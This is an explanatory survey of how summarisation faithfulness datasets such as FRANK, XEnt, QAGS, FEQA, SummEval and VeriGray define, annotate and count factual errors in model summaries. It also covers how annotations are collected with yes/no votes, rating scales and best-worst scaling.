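"Entity error" means something different in each scheme. Pagnoni and colleagues count "the COVID-19 vaccine" as an entity error when a summary wrongly says the FDA approved it. Goyal and Durrett limit entity errors to mistakes in the name, number or date itself, and class a predicate with the wrong participant as an event error. They would call this example an event error because "COVID-19" is a correct name from the article, used in the wrong role.

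FRANK's circumstance category does not depend on whether the wrong detail comes from the article. If the summary gave the year as 2017 instead of 2014, the error could still be a circumstance error in FRANK, but Goyal and Durrett would label it extrinsic instead of intrinsic.

A FRANK worker would mark the sentence as wrong and tick perhaps three categories, without recording which words each one refers to. Goyal and Durrett would highlight five errors and label each with a type. The same summary would therefore count as one wrong sentence or five errors, depending on the unit.

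### A common taxonomy

To compare detectors by type of error, Tang and colleagues needed one set of labels for XSumFaith, FRANK, CLIFF and Goyal and Durrett's data. They listed 16 error types from earlier papers, including negation, number and pronoun errors, and arranged them in a hierarchy. They found that most could be classified by whether the error is intrinsic or extrinsic and whether it affects a noun phrase or a predicate. A noun phrase here is a subject, an object or the object of a preposition, and a predicate is the main verb and any closely related adverbs. They discarded discourse errors as too rare and added intrinsic and extrinsic categories for errors that cover an entire sentence.

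*Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization* (Chan, Zeng and Ji, 2023) gives an example of each of the four main types. In the news article it uses, a boy, David, is on a FaceTime call to his father when he sees flames engulfing the house, and he wakes his mother, Marcy Smith.

| | Noun phrase | Predicate |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | David was on FaceTime with *Marcy Smith*. | David was *engulfed*. |
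| Extrinsic | David was on FaceTime with *Maggie Smith*. | David was *eating*. |

Tang and colleagues converted the original labels by rule:

| Dataset | Original label | Unified label |
|---|---|---|
| XSumFaith and CLIFF | Span that contains a predicate | Predicate, still intrinsic or extrinsic as marked |
| XSumFaith and CLIFF | Any other span | Noun phrase, still intrinsic or extrinsic as marked |
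| Goyal and Durrett | Entity, noun phrase | Noun phrase |
| Goyal and Durrett | Event | Predicate |
| Goyal and Durrett | Other | Entire sentence |
| FRANK | Entity, out of article | Extrinsic noun phrase |
| FRANK | Predicate, grammatical | Extrinsic predicate |
| FRANK | Circumstance, coreference | Intrinsic noun phrase |
| FRANK | All others | Intrinsic predicate |

To check these rules, Tang and colleagues inspected 30 incorrect summaries each from XSumFaith, FRANK and CLIFF and judged the conversion to be over 90% accurate. They attributed several of the apparent mistakes to the original annotation, where they would have swapped the intrinsic and extrinsic labels. They also checked all 150 of Goyal and Durrett's summaries by hand, and most of their corrections were to event errors, which can occur in a noun phrase as well as in a predicate.

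FRANK's labels converted least accurately. Its categories don't match the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors, so converting them requires assuming one or the other. The conversion rules label all entity errors extrinsic, including FRANK's example of the COVID-19 vaccine, which comes from the article. They also label every out-of-article error a noun-phrase error, although Tang and colleagues found that some were in the predicate. FRANK's example of a grammatical error becomes extrinsic too, even though the article contains nearly all of its words.

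In the other datasets, a program or a person can settle such questions by looking at the highlighted words, but FRANK has only a label for the whole sentence. Highlights can also mislead, since a long one that contains a verb is classed as a predicate error even if only the noun is wrong.

The COVID-19 error in the invented summary can receive three different labels. It is an intrinsic noun-phrase error under Tang and colleagues' definitions, because it misuses an object from the article. Converting its FRANK label makes it an extrinsic noun-phrase error, and converting its Goyal and Durrett label makes it an intrinsic predicate error until someone corrects the label by hand.

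The same problem could affect much of the XSum data. In FRANK's results for the four XSum systems, entity and out-of-article errors together make up between about 60% (PtGen) and 75% (TransS2S) of the error types. The conversion puts all of these errors into the extrinsic noun-phrase category. Tang and colleagues left FRANK out when they tested detectors by error type, and they recommended that future datasets follow their taxonomy and reuse existing definitions.

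### How later work uses the categories

Researchers still use these typologies but often change what the categories mean. *FRSUM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reduces FRANK's typology to five types and defines an entity error as one involving an entity that is in the article, the reverse of Tang and colleagues' assumption. Two professional annotators counted the errors in summaries by T5, a pre-trained Transformer similar to BART. For 100 XSum summaries, the averages were 24.5 entity, 27 circumstance, 35 out-of-article, 16 predicate and 1 other error. Extrinsic errors make up 34% of the total if only out-of-article errors count as extrinsic, as FRANK's definition suggests, and 73% under Tang and colleagues' conversion.

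*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), a study of book-length summaries by recent language models, also treats entity errors as a kind of intrinsic error. It reports that 95% of errors were extrinsic. Of the intrinsic errors, 54% were wrong relations and 45% wrong entities. The extrinsic share is far above Goyal and Durrett's 60%, but the texts, summarisers and definitions all differ, so the gap does not show that newer models invent more.

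Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, instructed language models to insert an error of a chosen type into a correct text, so they did not have to assign types afterwards. They kept FRANK's categories except for grammatical errors, which they considered a matter of fluency. But they counted changing "the company forecast growth" to "the company grew" as a predicate error, while Pagnoni and colleagues listed modality (whether something is certain, possible or predicted) among the circumstances.

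Bai and colleagues tested whether models could name the error type, or recognise that there was no error, in 519 manually checked examples. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, averaged 49% across the seven possible answers and found only 17% of the discourse link errors. The older GPT-4o reached 65% when the prompt included a worked example. A small model that Bai and colleagues had trained on errors made in the same way as those in the test reached 92%, which suggests that a model can learn the categories when the errors follow a fixed procedure, though errors in real summaries don't. Bai and colleagues also tested on FRANK, but reduced its labels to yes or no because its error types overlap.

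Chan and colleagues trained a detector to predict Tang and colleagues' four error types in real summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, because its training and test data included the converted FRANK annotations.

Other recent papers put the definitions into instructions for language models or annotators:

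- *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) uses FRANK's seven categories unchanged to test language models as critics of summaries.
- *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) has four types: out-of-article, entity, relation and sentence errors. A sentence error contradicts the source completely.
- *Where did you get that?* (2025) adapts FRANK to check summaries against the specific passages offered as their sources. A grammatical error there is a fault in the source passage, not in the summary.
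- *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) has ChatGPT choose from a single list in which "intrinsic", "extrinsic", "noun" and "predicate" are separate options, although every error in Tang and colleagues' taxonomy is one of the first two and one of the last two. Its noun errors include wrong events, which Tang and colleagues' conversion treats as predicate errors.

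Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, propose describing each error in a separate sentence instead of marking entities or spans. In their example, the police investigate Philips and let it continue operating, but the summary says the police ordered Amazon to "cease operations". Highlighting the passage about the order does not show whether the mistake is the order itself or who gave it, whereas a written description can. But two people will describe the same error in different words, so Peisakhovsky and colleagues had to use another language model to match the descriptions when comparing a model's list of errors with the annotators' list.

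## Does a true statement that is missing from the article count as an error?

The error categories in FRANK, like those of Goyal and Durrett, describe how a summary departs from its article, whether or not the summary is true. In an example from Cao and colleagues, BART expanded the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name are correct and help readers who do not follow European politics, but whether they count as an error depends on the dataset's rules.

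| Dataset | Likely label for the name and title | Does it count as an error? |
|---|---|---|
| XSumFaith | Extrinsic spans, in a summary that a later check finds true | Yes in the hallucination rate, no in the rate that also accepts true summaries |
| FRANK | Out-of-article error | Yes |
| Goyal and Durrett | Extrinsic entity and noun-phrase errors | Yes |
| DeFacto | Unfaithful summary, with a correction that deletes the additions | Yes |
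| QAGS-XSum | Supported if the story's opening line contains them | Depends on the opening line |
| XEnt | Factual hallucination | Has its own category |
| CLIFF | World knowledge | Has its own category |

In XSumFaith, a true statement can also be labelled an intrinsic hallucination. Maynez and colleagues give the example of an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of US president without making clear that he holds it. If a journalist writes "President Obama" in the summary, they class it as intrinsic, even though it is true, because it combines two things from the article in a way the article does not support. Juncker's title would be a similar case if the article mentioned the Commission elsewhere. Such cases are rare in machine summaries. Only 9 of the 500 from BertS2S had an intrinsic error and were still judged true.

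### Arguments for and against true additions

Maynez and colleagues argue that people who summarise a text in their own words naturally draw on what they already know. A good sports report, for instance, reflects an understanding of the game. They accept true additions only if these improve the summary, but they did not ask readers whether the additions did so. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also suggests that true additions could improve summaries, and notes that little work had evaluated them.

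Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022) give an example of a useful addition in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*. An XSum article reports a fire at "Plasgran in Manea Road, Wimblington", and the reference summary calls the site a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire, an explanation most readers would need. Dong and colleagues found that 59.9% of the locations in XSum's reference summaries do not appear in the articles. They could recover about a third of these from Wikidata, a public database of facts, by looking up the names in the article and following a single link. Many of the journalists' additions are therefore background knowledge closely connected to the story.

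Pagnoni and colleagues allow a summary to contain only what a reader can deduce from the article. They state this as a definition, without arguing for it, but it has practical advantages. Annotators need only the article, so their labels depend less on what they know or how well they search the web. The rule also guards against misattribution. Someone who reads a summary of a BBC story will reasonably assume that the BBC reported what is in it, and this assumption is wrong if the model supplied a fact from its training, even a true one.

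How much a true addition matters depends on the purpose of the summary. Adding that Wimblington is in Cambridgeshire helps a reader who wants to know what happened there, but a lawyer who wants to know what a witness statement contains does not want any additions, even accurate ones.

False additions look like true ones. The summariser that Dong and colleagues used placed the Wimblington fire in Oxfordshire, and a reader without local knowledge would not know this was wrong. Anyone who accepts true additions therefore needs a way to check whether an addition is true.

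On XSum, part of the disagreement arises because each story's opening line is removed from the article and used as the reference summary. Cao and colleagues examined 7,358 entities that appeared in one BART model's summaries but not in the articles, and that their detector classified as true. They found 50.5% of them in the reference summaries. Annotators with the full BBC stories would have seen those names and numbers, so even a strict rule could accept many of them.

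### How XEnt separates true additions from false ones

Cao and colleagues created XEnt because no existing dataset labelled individual entities as hallucinated or true. They ran BART on 800 randomly chosen articles from XSum's test set, and two of the authors and three graduate students labelled the 2,838 entities in the summaries. Their procedure amounts to three questions:

1. Can a reader infer the entity from the article, in the context where the summary uses it? If so, it is non-hallucinated.
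2. If not, does it misrepresent something in the article, such as a number that belongs to a different event? If so, it is an intrinsic hallucination.
3. Otherwise, does Wikipedia or a Google search confirm it? If so, it is a factual hallucination. If the search disproves it or finds nothing either way, it is a non-factual hallucination.

| Label | Entities | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-hallucinated | 1,921 | 67.69% | "Edinburgh Zoo", which the article names |
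| Factual hallucination | 441 | 15.54% | "Cardiff", as the location of a park that the article calls only Marl Park |
| Non-factual hallucination | 421 | 14.83% | "Waverley", as the name of the Sydney cafe where a gunman held hostages |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 55 | 1.94% | "Swansea", as the site of a power station collapse, when it was a victim's home town |

Cao and colleagues conclude that more than half of the hallucinated entities are factual. This is correct (51%) if one excludes intrinsic hallucinations, as they did in their detector experiments. If one includes them, the share is 48% (441 of 917). The annotators agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 on the 800 entities used to measure agreement. This statistic corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect.

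In XSumFaith, by contrast, annotators judged only about 7% of the hallucinated summaries to be true. One reason is that the annotators judged whole summaries rather than individual entities. BART is also a stronger model than the four in XSumFaith. The two datasets have no summariser in common, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributes.

XEnt has no labels for errors outside entities. The summary about the Sydney siege also says that two women died, but one of the victims, Tori Johnson, was a man. Since "women" is not a named entity, the summary would have no entity errors if "Waverley" were corrected, but it would still be wrong.

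Labeling unverifiable entities non-factual probably makes BART look less accurate than it is. If BART adds a correct first name, an annotator can easily confirm it for a prime minister but may find nothing for a village shopkeeper, and must then label the name non-factual. The 421 non-factual hallucinations therefore include some entities that nobody could verify, and Cao and colleagues do not report how many. Labeling such entities factual would be worse, because it would reward a model for inventing details too obscure to check.

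### Can a program do the checking?

Few publishers could afford to have five people search the web for every name in their summaries. Cao and colleagues therefore built a detector that estimates whether an entity is true without looking anything up. It compares two probabilities from language models:

prior = P(entity | rest of the summary)

posterior = P(entity | rest of the summary, article)

They expected that seeing the article would raise the probability of a false entity only slightly. The posterior, which is the probability given the article, averaged 0.76 for non-hallucinated entities, 0.60 for factual hallucinations and 0.13 for non-factual ones. The detector classifies a new entity using the labelled entities with the most similar probabilities and whether the new entity appears in the article.

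The detector recognised 85% of the factual hallucinations but only 56% of the non-factual ones. Of the entities it classified as factual hallucinations, 61% really were. A publisher using it to keep true additions would therefore also keep many false ones.

Cao and colleagues also used the detector to train a summariser, penalising entities the detector classified as non-factual but not those it classified as true additions, or "factual hallucinations". The share of entities classified as factual rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and the share classified as factual hallucinations rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. Because they used the same detector to guide the training and measure the results, these figures may overstate the improvement.

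Another approach is to train the summariser to leave out details that the article does not support. *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes an article about a new cancer research centre in Manchester. The article does not state the amount of the centre's government funding, but the reference summary gives it as £12.8m. BART's six most probable summaries gave six different amounts, from £1.2m to £5m, all wrong. BART had learned that such a sentence usually contains a sum of money, but not what the sum was in this case.

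They trained a version of BART that could reject a word instead of choosing one. For each of 835 labelled entities in XEnt's test set, they then gave the model the summary up to that entity and recorded its next output.

| XEnt label | Entities | Kept the same entity | Rejected it or used a vaguer description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-hallucinated | 583 | 81.8% | 18.1% |
| Factual hallucination | 118 | 64.4% | 33.0% |
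| Non-factual hallucination | 134 | 17.2% | 82.1% |

The model left out most of the false additions, but also a third of the true ones. Under FRANK's rule both omissions are improvements, but for anyone who finds the true additions useful, losing them is a drawback of removing the false ones.

### Facts that change after publication

Information that a model adds to a summary can be true when the model learns it but false by the time the model uses it. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested PEGASUS on news published after its training data in *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* The model's summary of a 2021 article about President Joe Biden called him "Vice President Joe Biden". Its summary of a BBC article about the coronavirus outbreak in 2020 included "Prime Minister David Cameron", although Cameron had left office in 2016 and the article mentions Boris Johnson.

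Cheang and colleagues divided hallucinations into three types. Factual hallucinations were true when the article appeared, outdated ones had been true earlier, and non-verifiable ones had no support at any time. Four authors labelled the summaries, with two judging each one. They sampled 150 BBC articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that 61% of the summaries by PEGASUS, trained on XSum, contained a hallucination, and 40% contained an outdated one. These figures appear to include only summaries on which both annotators agreed. The annotators' labels matched for 72% of the sample, or 108 summaries, and both percentages correspond to whole numbers of summaries out of 108.

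These rates do not apply to news in general, because Cheang and colleagues chose articles involving politicians whose positions had changed. On CNN articles chosen in the same way, a version of PEGASUS trained on CNN/DailyMail produced outdated hallucinations in only 4% of summaries. Cheang and colleagues attribute the higher rates of the XSum-trained models to the unsupported names in XSum's reference summaries. A Transformer trained only on XSum, with no pre-training, also produced outdated hallucinations in 33% of its BBC summaries, so training on XSum alone can cause these errors.

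Cao and colleagues found a similar source for the true additions in XEnt, many of which BART had probably learned from other BBC stories. They compared a language model trained on XSum with one trained on CNN/DailyMail, and many of the factual hallucinations had a high probability only under the XSum model. Entities with the largest gap in probability between the two models appeared an average of 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum training examples, but 0.77 times in the ten most similar CNN/DailyMail examples.

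XSum's training and test articles come from the same years, so facts a model memorises in training are usually still true for the test articles. XEnt found that about half of the additions are true, but that share depends partly on the random split and would probably be lower for later news.

Annotators also need to know the date at which a statement must be true. Cheang and colleagues use the date of publication. Cao and colleagues do not specify a date, but their Juncker example is factual only as of the article's date, because he had left office by the time they published XEnt in 2021. Automatic checks have the same problem. Dong and colleagues point out that Wikidata listed Biden as US president, although he was not yet president when the XSum articles appeared.

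### A separate category for outside knowledge

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) argues that annotators disagree partly because their instructions do not specify how much outside knowledge they may use. In one example, the article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Annotators who know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket would call the summary supported, but others might not.

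Their scheme puts such sentences in a separate category, Out-Dependent. In the definitions below, D is the article, s is a sentence in the summary, and E is outside knowledge, not including general knowledge of the language.

| Label | Definition |
|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D implies s, and D contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in s |
| Implicitly-Supported | D implies s, but does not state all of it |
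| Out-Dependent | D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do |
| Fabricated | D does not contradict s, and D and E together do not imply it |
| Contradicting | D implies that s is false |
| Ambiguous | s or D has several readings that lead to different labels |
| No-Fact | s makes no factual claim |

The sentence about Juncker would be Out-Dependent if the article supports the rest of it. A true sentence with no connection to the article would also be Out-Dependent, because E alone would imply it. The category identifies sentences that nobody can verify from the article alone, but it does not distinguish a helpful explanation from an irrelevant fact. The definitions also assume that the article and outside knowledge never conflict, so they give no clear answer when the article is mistaken or out of date.

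Ding and colleagues applied the scheme to the 412 summaries (2,044 sentences) in their VeriGray dataset. The articles came from FaithBench, another 2025 benchmark, and not specifically from XSum. The dataset includes FaithBench's summaries and new ones by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Two graduate students labelled the sentences and reviewed each other's work. To label a sentence Out-Dependent, they had to cite a reliable web page that supported it. Five language models then checked all labels except Out-Dependent and Ambiguous, and the students reviewed any that a model disputed.

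Across all models, 74% of sentences were supported (61% explicitly and 13% implicitly), about 15% were fabricated or contradicted the article, 9% were Out-Dependent and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. For GPT-5, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous, so its error rate would rise to about 22% if every sentence the article did not clearly support counted as an error.

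FaithBench already had two labels for uncertain cases. "Benign" applies to hallucinations that a reader would accept because of world knowledge, common sense or logic, and "questionable" applies to cases where the answer may depend on who is asked. Ding and colleagues consider these definitions too vague and list several cases they think are mislabeled.

| Article | Summary | FaithBench label | VeriGray label |
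|---|---|---|---|
| This is the Booker Prize's 46th year | The shortlist is for the 2014 prize | Consistent (all annotators) | Out-Dependent |
| Another explosion hit the plant in July 2013 | The plant's last explosion was in July 2013 | Questionable (two of three) | Out-Dependent |
| Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace" | Turkey claims the jet ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace | Unwanted hallucination (all annotators) | Ambiguous |
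| Five holes-in-one in a day equalled a record | Camilo Villegas equalled the record with two | Benign (one of four), questionable (two of four) | Fabricated |

The golf summary is wrong under any rule, because the record belonged to the day, not to Villegas. The Booker case is a disagreement about definitions, since FaithBench's annotators could reasonably treat the year as common knowledge. The label for the jet summary is debatable. "Its" could refer to Turkey or to the jet's side, but an annotator who knew that Turkey had accused the jet of entering Turkish airspace would call the summary wrong, not ambiguous.

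Ding and colleagues gave several language models the definitions and tested them as detectors. All of them detected only a small share of the sentences in the new Out-Dependent category and classified most of the rest as supported. GPT-5 became more precise when it could search the web pages that the annotators had saved, but it did not find more of these sentences. That test was favourable, since a detector in ordinary use would have to find the right pages itself.

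## What do yes/no votes, rating scales and rankings record?

Other faithfulness studies gave annotators a simpler task than sorting sentences into seven categories or marking the wrong words. Annotators answered yes or no for each sentence, rated a summary on a scale, or picked the best and worst of several summaries. These answers are quicker to collect, but only yes/no votes give an error rate directly.

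### Yes/no votes in QAGS

Wang and colleagues collected judgements on 239 summaries that BART generated for XSum articles. Mechanical Turk workers in the United States saw the article with one summary sentence at a time and decided whether the sentence was consistent with the article. They had to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent and copied sentences as consistent, and briefly explain each decision.

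Each task included two control sentences, one copied from the article and one made by garbling two article sentences together. Workers had to judge both correctly and spend at least 30 seconds on the task. Those who passed every check earned a dollar per summary, and the rest earned 15 cents.

Three workers judged each summary. The majority vote decides the label of each sentence, and the summary's score is the share of its sentences that are consistent:

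score = sentences with at least two "yes" votes / all sentences in the summary

For XSum's one-sentence summaries, the score is 0 or 1. According to *TRUE* (2022), the benchmark of yes-or-no labels, 48.5% of the 239 summaries (116) are consistent, so the error rate per summary is 51.5%. The rate would probably be higher if Wang and colleagues had not put each story's opening line back into the article.

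Workers also judged 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries generated by the Bottom-Up model. *TRUE* gives the share of consistent summaries as 48.1%, almost the same as for XSum, but these summaries have several sentences, and a summary counts as consistent only if every sentence is. If every summary had three sentences and errors were independent, about 78% of sentences would have to be consistent for 48% of summaries to be. The error rate per sentence is therefore probably much lower on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum, although the rates per summary are almost equal.

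A yes/no label does not show where an error is or how serious it is. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the article says that the activist Phyllis Schlafly died aged 92, but the summary gives her age as 87. That one wrong number makes the summary inconsistent. They also discuss a summary of the 2019 London Bridge attack that gets the attacker's first name and the location wrong. It also says he was armed with a fire extinguisher, which a member of the public had actually used against him. This story is too recent to be in XSum, but under the same rules its summary would get the same label as the one about Schlafly.

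### How FEQA removes nonsensical sentences

Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, developed a detector that works much like QAGS, and collected their own human judgements to test it. In a pilot study, workers often disagreed about incoherent sentences. One summary said that Chelsea had beaten Chelsea 5–3, and it is hard to say whether an article supports a result that makes no sense. Durmus and colleagues therefore split the task into steps:

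1. Workers read the sentence without the article and decide whether it makes sense. They mark incomplete sentences as nonsensical.
2. If the sentence makes sense, they say whether it is grammatical or has minor problems. Either answer allows it to continue.
3. If at least four of five workers found the sentence meaningful, it can go on to the faithfulness task. Workers there see it with the article and judge whether it is faithful, without using general knowledge.
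4. If a worker judges it unfaithful, the worker says whether the information is missing from the article or conflicts with it.

The nonsensical XSum sentences include one in which Stoke City beat Stoke City and another in which Johnny Depp's management group sues itself. Both are grammatical, so annotators with a rule to reject only ungrammatical sentences would still have to decide how to label them.

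For each system, Durmus and colleagues sampled 1,000 sentences for the first task and 200 of the meaningful ones for the second. Five workers judged each sentence in both tasks. The XSum systems were the pointer-generator, TConvS2S and BERTSum. The systems' scores are average shares of votes, so a sentence that three of five workers call faithful counts as 60% faithful, whereas a majority rule would count it as entirely faithful.

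| XSum system | "Meaningful" votes | "Faithful" votes, meaningful sentences only | "Unfaithful" votes, meaningful sentences only | Estimated share nonsensical or unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 65.9% | 40.3% | 59.7% | 73% |
| TConvS2S | 70.9% | 39.0% | 61.0% | 72% |
| BERTSum | 90.4% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 45% |

The last column estimates the error rate if nonsensical sentences counted as errors. If m is the share of "meaningful" votes and f the share of "faithful" votes among meaningful sentences, the estimate is 1 − m × f. For PtGen, this is 1 − 0.659 × 0.403, or about 73%. The estimate is approximate because sentences needed four of five votes to pass the filter, and Durmus and colleagues do not report how many did.

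Discarding nonsensical sentences helps the weaker systems most. The gap between PtGen and BERTSum is about 20 percentage points among meaningful sentences but 28 when nonsensical ones count as errors. Counting them as errors also moves PtGen from marginally better than TConvS2S to marginally worse.

It makes sense to separate nonsense from fluent falsehoods, since readers can spot nonsense but may believe a fluent falsehood. However, someone choosing a summariser needs to know about both. PtGen's error rate of 59.7% could easily suggest that the other 40.3% of its summaries are usable, when the usable share of all its output is probably closer to 27%.

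Durmus and colleagues also excluded sentences that were copied whole from the article or were an unbroken part of one of its sentences, because these are very likely to be faithful. None of the three systems produced such sentences on XSum, but they made up about 70% of PtGen's output on CNN/DailyMail. Workers voted 30% of PtGen's remaining meaningful sentences there "unfaithful". If all the copied sentences are faithful, the rate over its whole output is about 9%.

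### The five-point scale in SummEval

Rating scales can record that one summary is slightly wrong and another badly wrong. Researchers usually call them Likert scales, after a method in which people rate how strongly they agree with a statement. The points may also run from very poor to very good.

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of summaries that 16 systems generated from 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. It contains no XSum summaries. Five Mechanical Turk workers and three people who had written papers on summarisation rated each summary on a five-point scale for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Consistency meant faithfulness to the article, and annotators had to lower the score for hallucinated facts. The three experts went through the summaries twice, and in the second round they re-examined ratings that were far from their colleagues'.

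The experts' average consistency scores were close to the maximum for most systems. BART averaged 4.94, two versions of PEGASUS 4.91 and 4.85, and the pointer-generator 4.65. The corpus's reference summaries averaged 4.47, partly because some included links and teasers for other stories.

BART's average of 4.94 does not show how many of its summaries contain an error. Three experts rated 100 summaries, so an average 0.06 below the maximum means they deducted about 18 points in total. They could have taken one point from each of 18 summaries or given two summaries very low scores. Individual ratings are more informative, and *TRUE* reports that all three experts gave full marks for consistency to 81.6% of the 1,600 summaries.

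The crowd workers' ratings barely correlated with the experts'. One summary was factually correct but repeated words, as in "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Fabbri and colleagues think the workers treated repetition as a factual problem. A low consistency rating may therefore reflect a general dislike of the summary.

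People also use the same rating scale differently. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, point out that one person's 7 may be another's 8 and that some annotators favour one part of the scale. In their study, workers used a nine-point scale to rate how positive or negative words and short phrases were. When a worker rated the same item again, the rating changed 37% of the time.

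### Best-worst scaling

Asking annotators to compare items instead of scoring them can avoid these problems. Comparing every pair soon requires many judgments, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. In best-worst scaling, annotators see a few items together and pick only the best and the worst.

Suppose three workers compare the following summaries of the earlier article about the Ebola vaccine. The summaries are ordered by how seriously they depart from the article, although people could disagree about the order of B and C.

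- **A:** The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2019.
- **B:** The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014.
- **C:** China has started trials of the COVID-19 vaccine.
- **D:** The FDA rejected the COVID-19 vaccine in 2014.

The first worker picks A as the most faithful and D as the least. These choices settle five of the six pairs: A is better than B, C and D, and both B and C are better than D. The order of B and C remains unknown. The second worker makes the same choices, while the third picks A as the most faithful and C as the least.

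Kiritchenko and Mohammad use a simple score:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

The table compares these scores with yes/no labels and with ratings that the same three workers might have given.

| Summary | Yes/no label | Ratings | Average rating | Best-worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Faithful | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | (3 − 0) / 3 = 1.00 |
| B | Unfaithful | 3, 4, 2 | 3.0 | (0 − 0) / 3 = 0.00 |
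| C | Unfaithful | 3, 2, 1 | 2.0 | (0 − 1) / 3 = −0.33 |
| D | Unfaithful | 1, 1, 2 | 1.3 | (0 − 2) / 3 = −0.67 |

The yes/no labels give an error rate of 75%, but the best-worst scores give no error rate. If A said "late 2019" instead of "2019", it would contain an unsupported detail, because the article gives only the year, and the error rate would rise to 100%. The workers would probably still choose A as best, so the best-worst scores would stay the same.

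The scores also add up to zero however good or bad the summaries are, because annotators who pick a best summary also pick a worst one. A set of four faithful summaries can therefore get the same scores as a set of four unfaithful ones. Similarly, Tang and colleagues left a dataset of ranked pairs out of their pooled benchmark because both summaries in a pair could be faithful or both unfaithful.

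*What is this Article about?* (2019), from the team that created XSum, used best-worst scaling, but to judge informativeness and fluency, not factual errors. The strongest evidence that the method is reliable came from sentiment annotation. Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected the same number of annotations for 3,207 words and phrases with best-worst scaling and with a rating scale. They then split each set of annotations into halves and checked how closely the resulting rankings matched. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and the advantage was larger when there were fewer annotations. But sentiment varies by degree, whereas many summaries are simply faithful, and when workers compare only faithful summaries, there may be no real difference between the best and the worst.

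### Ratings and rankings of the same summaries

Xiangru Tang, Fabbri and colleagues tested both methods on faithfulness in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021). Liyan Tang, who led the work on the pooled benchmark, is a different researcher.

They sampled 100 articles from XSum and 100 from CNN/DailyMail, each with summaries from BART, PEGASUS, BERTSum and ProphetNet, which is pre-trained to predict several upcoming words at once. They divided each sample into 20 blocks, each with five articles and their 20 summaries. Three Mechanical Turk workers annotated each block, and no worker could annotate more than two blocks in the study. They recruited 350 workers and paid $5 per block, which took about 20 minutes.

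In the rating task, workers scored each summary's factual consistency from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). In the best-worst task, they chose the most and least consistent of the four summaries of an article, and had to choose even if all four seemed equally good or bad. For each corpus, the rating task produced 1,200 ratings and the best-worst task produced 300 judgements, each covering four summaries.

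Tang, Fabbri and colleagues measured reliability in two ways. Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely workers agree about individual summaries, with 0 for chance agreement and 100 for perfect agreement on the scale used here. Split-half reliability measures whether the study would rank the systems the same way with different workers. To calculate it, the researchers divided the annotations into two groups and correlated the groups' scores, with 100 for a perfect correlation.

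| Method | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 4.43 | 45.61 | 22.02 | 92.77 |
| Best-worst scaling | 15.82 | 87.65 | 24.77 | 90.31 |
| Ten-point scale | 12.87 | 51.36 | 29.51 | 94.85 |
| Best-worst scaling with value learning | 29.31 | 92.48 | 30.62 | 92.98 |

On CNN/DailyMail, best-worst scaling was far more reliable than the five-point scale. Workers rated most of those summaries 4 or 5, and Tang, Fabbri and colleagues suggest that having to pick a best and a worst summary made workers look for small differences. On XSum the two methods performed about equally well, with ratings scoring slightly higher on split-half reliability. The paper's abstract describes best-worst scaling as more reliable across datasets, which is true of agreement about individual summaries but not of the system scores on XSum.

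The average scores help explain this pattern. The paper does not give the method for converting best and worst choices into the scores below, but higher scores are better.

| System | CNN/DailyMail: five-point | CNN/DailyMail: best-worst | XSum: five-point | XSum: best-worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 4.02 | 3.59 | 3.43 | 3.57 |
| PEGASUS | 3.89 | 3.23 | 3.35 | 3.25 |
| ProphetNet | 3.86 | 3.10 | 3.29 | 3.36 |
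| BERTSum | 3.86 | 3.09 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| Average of the four | 3.91 | 3.25 | 3.22 | 3.25 |

On XSum, BERTSum's rating is half a point below the next system's. With only four systems, one rated far below the rest is enough to produce a high correlation between the two groups of workers, even if the groups disagree about the other three. On CNN/DailyMail, all four ratings are within 0.16 points of each other, so small differences between workers can reverse the order of the systems.

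Rankings leave out differences between the two corpora, as the bottom row also shows. Workers rated the CNN/DailyMail summaries considerably higher than the XSum ones, 3.91 against 3.22. But the best-worst scores average 3.25 on both corpora, because they compare only summaries of the same article.

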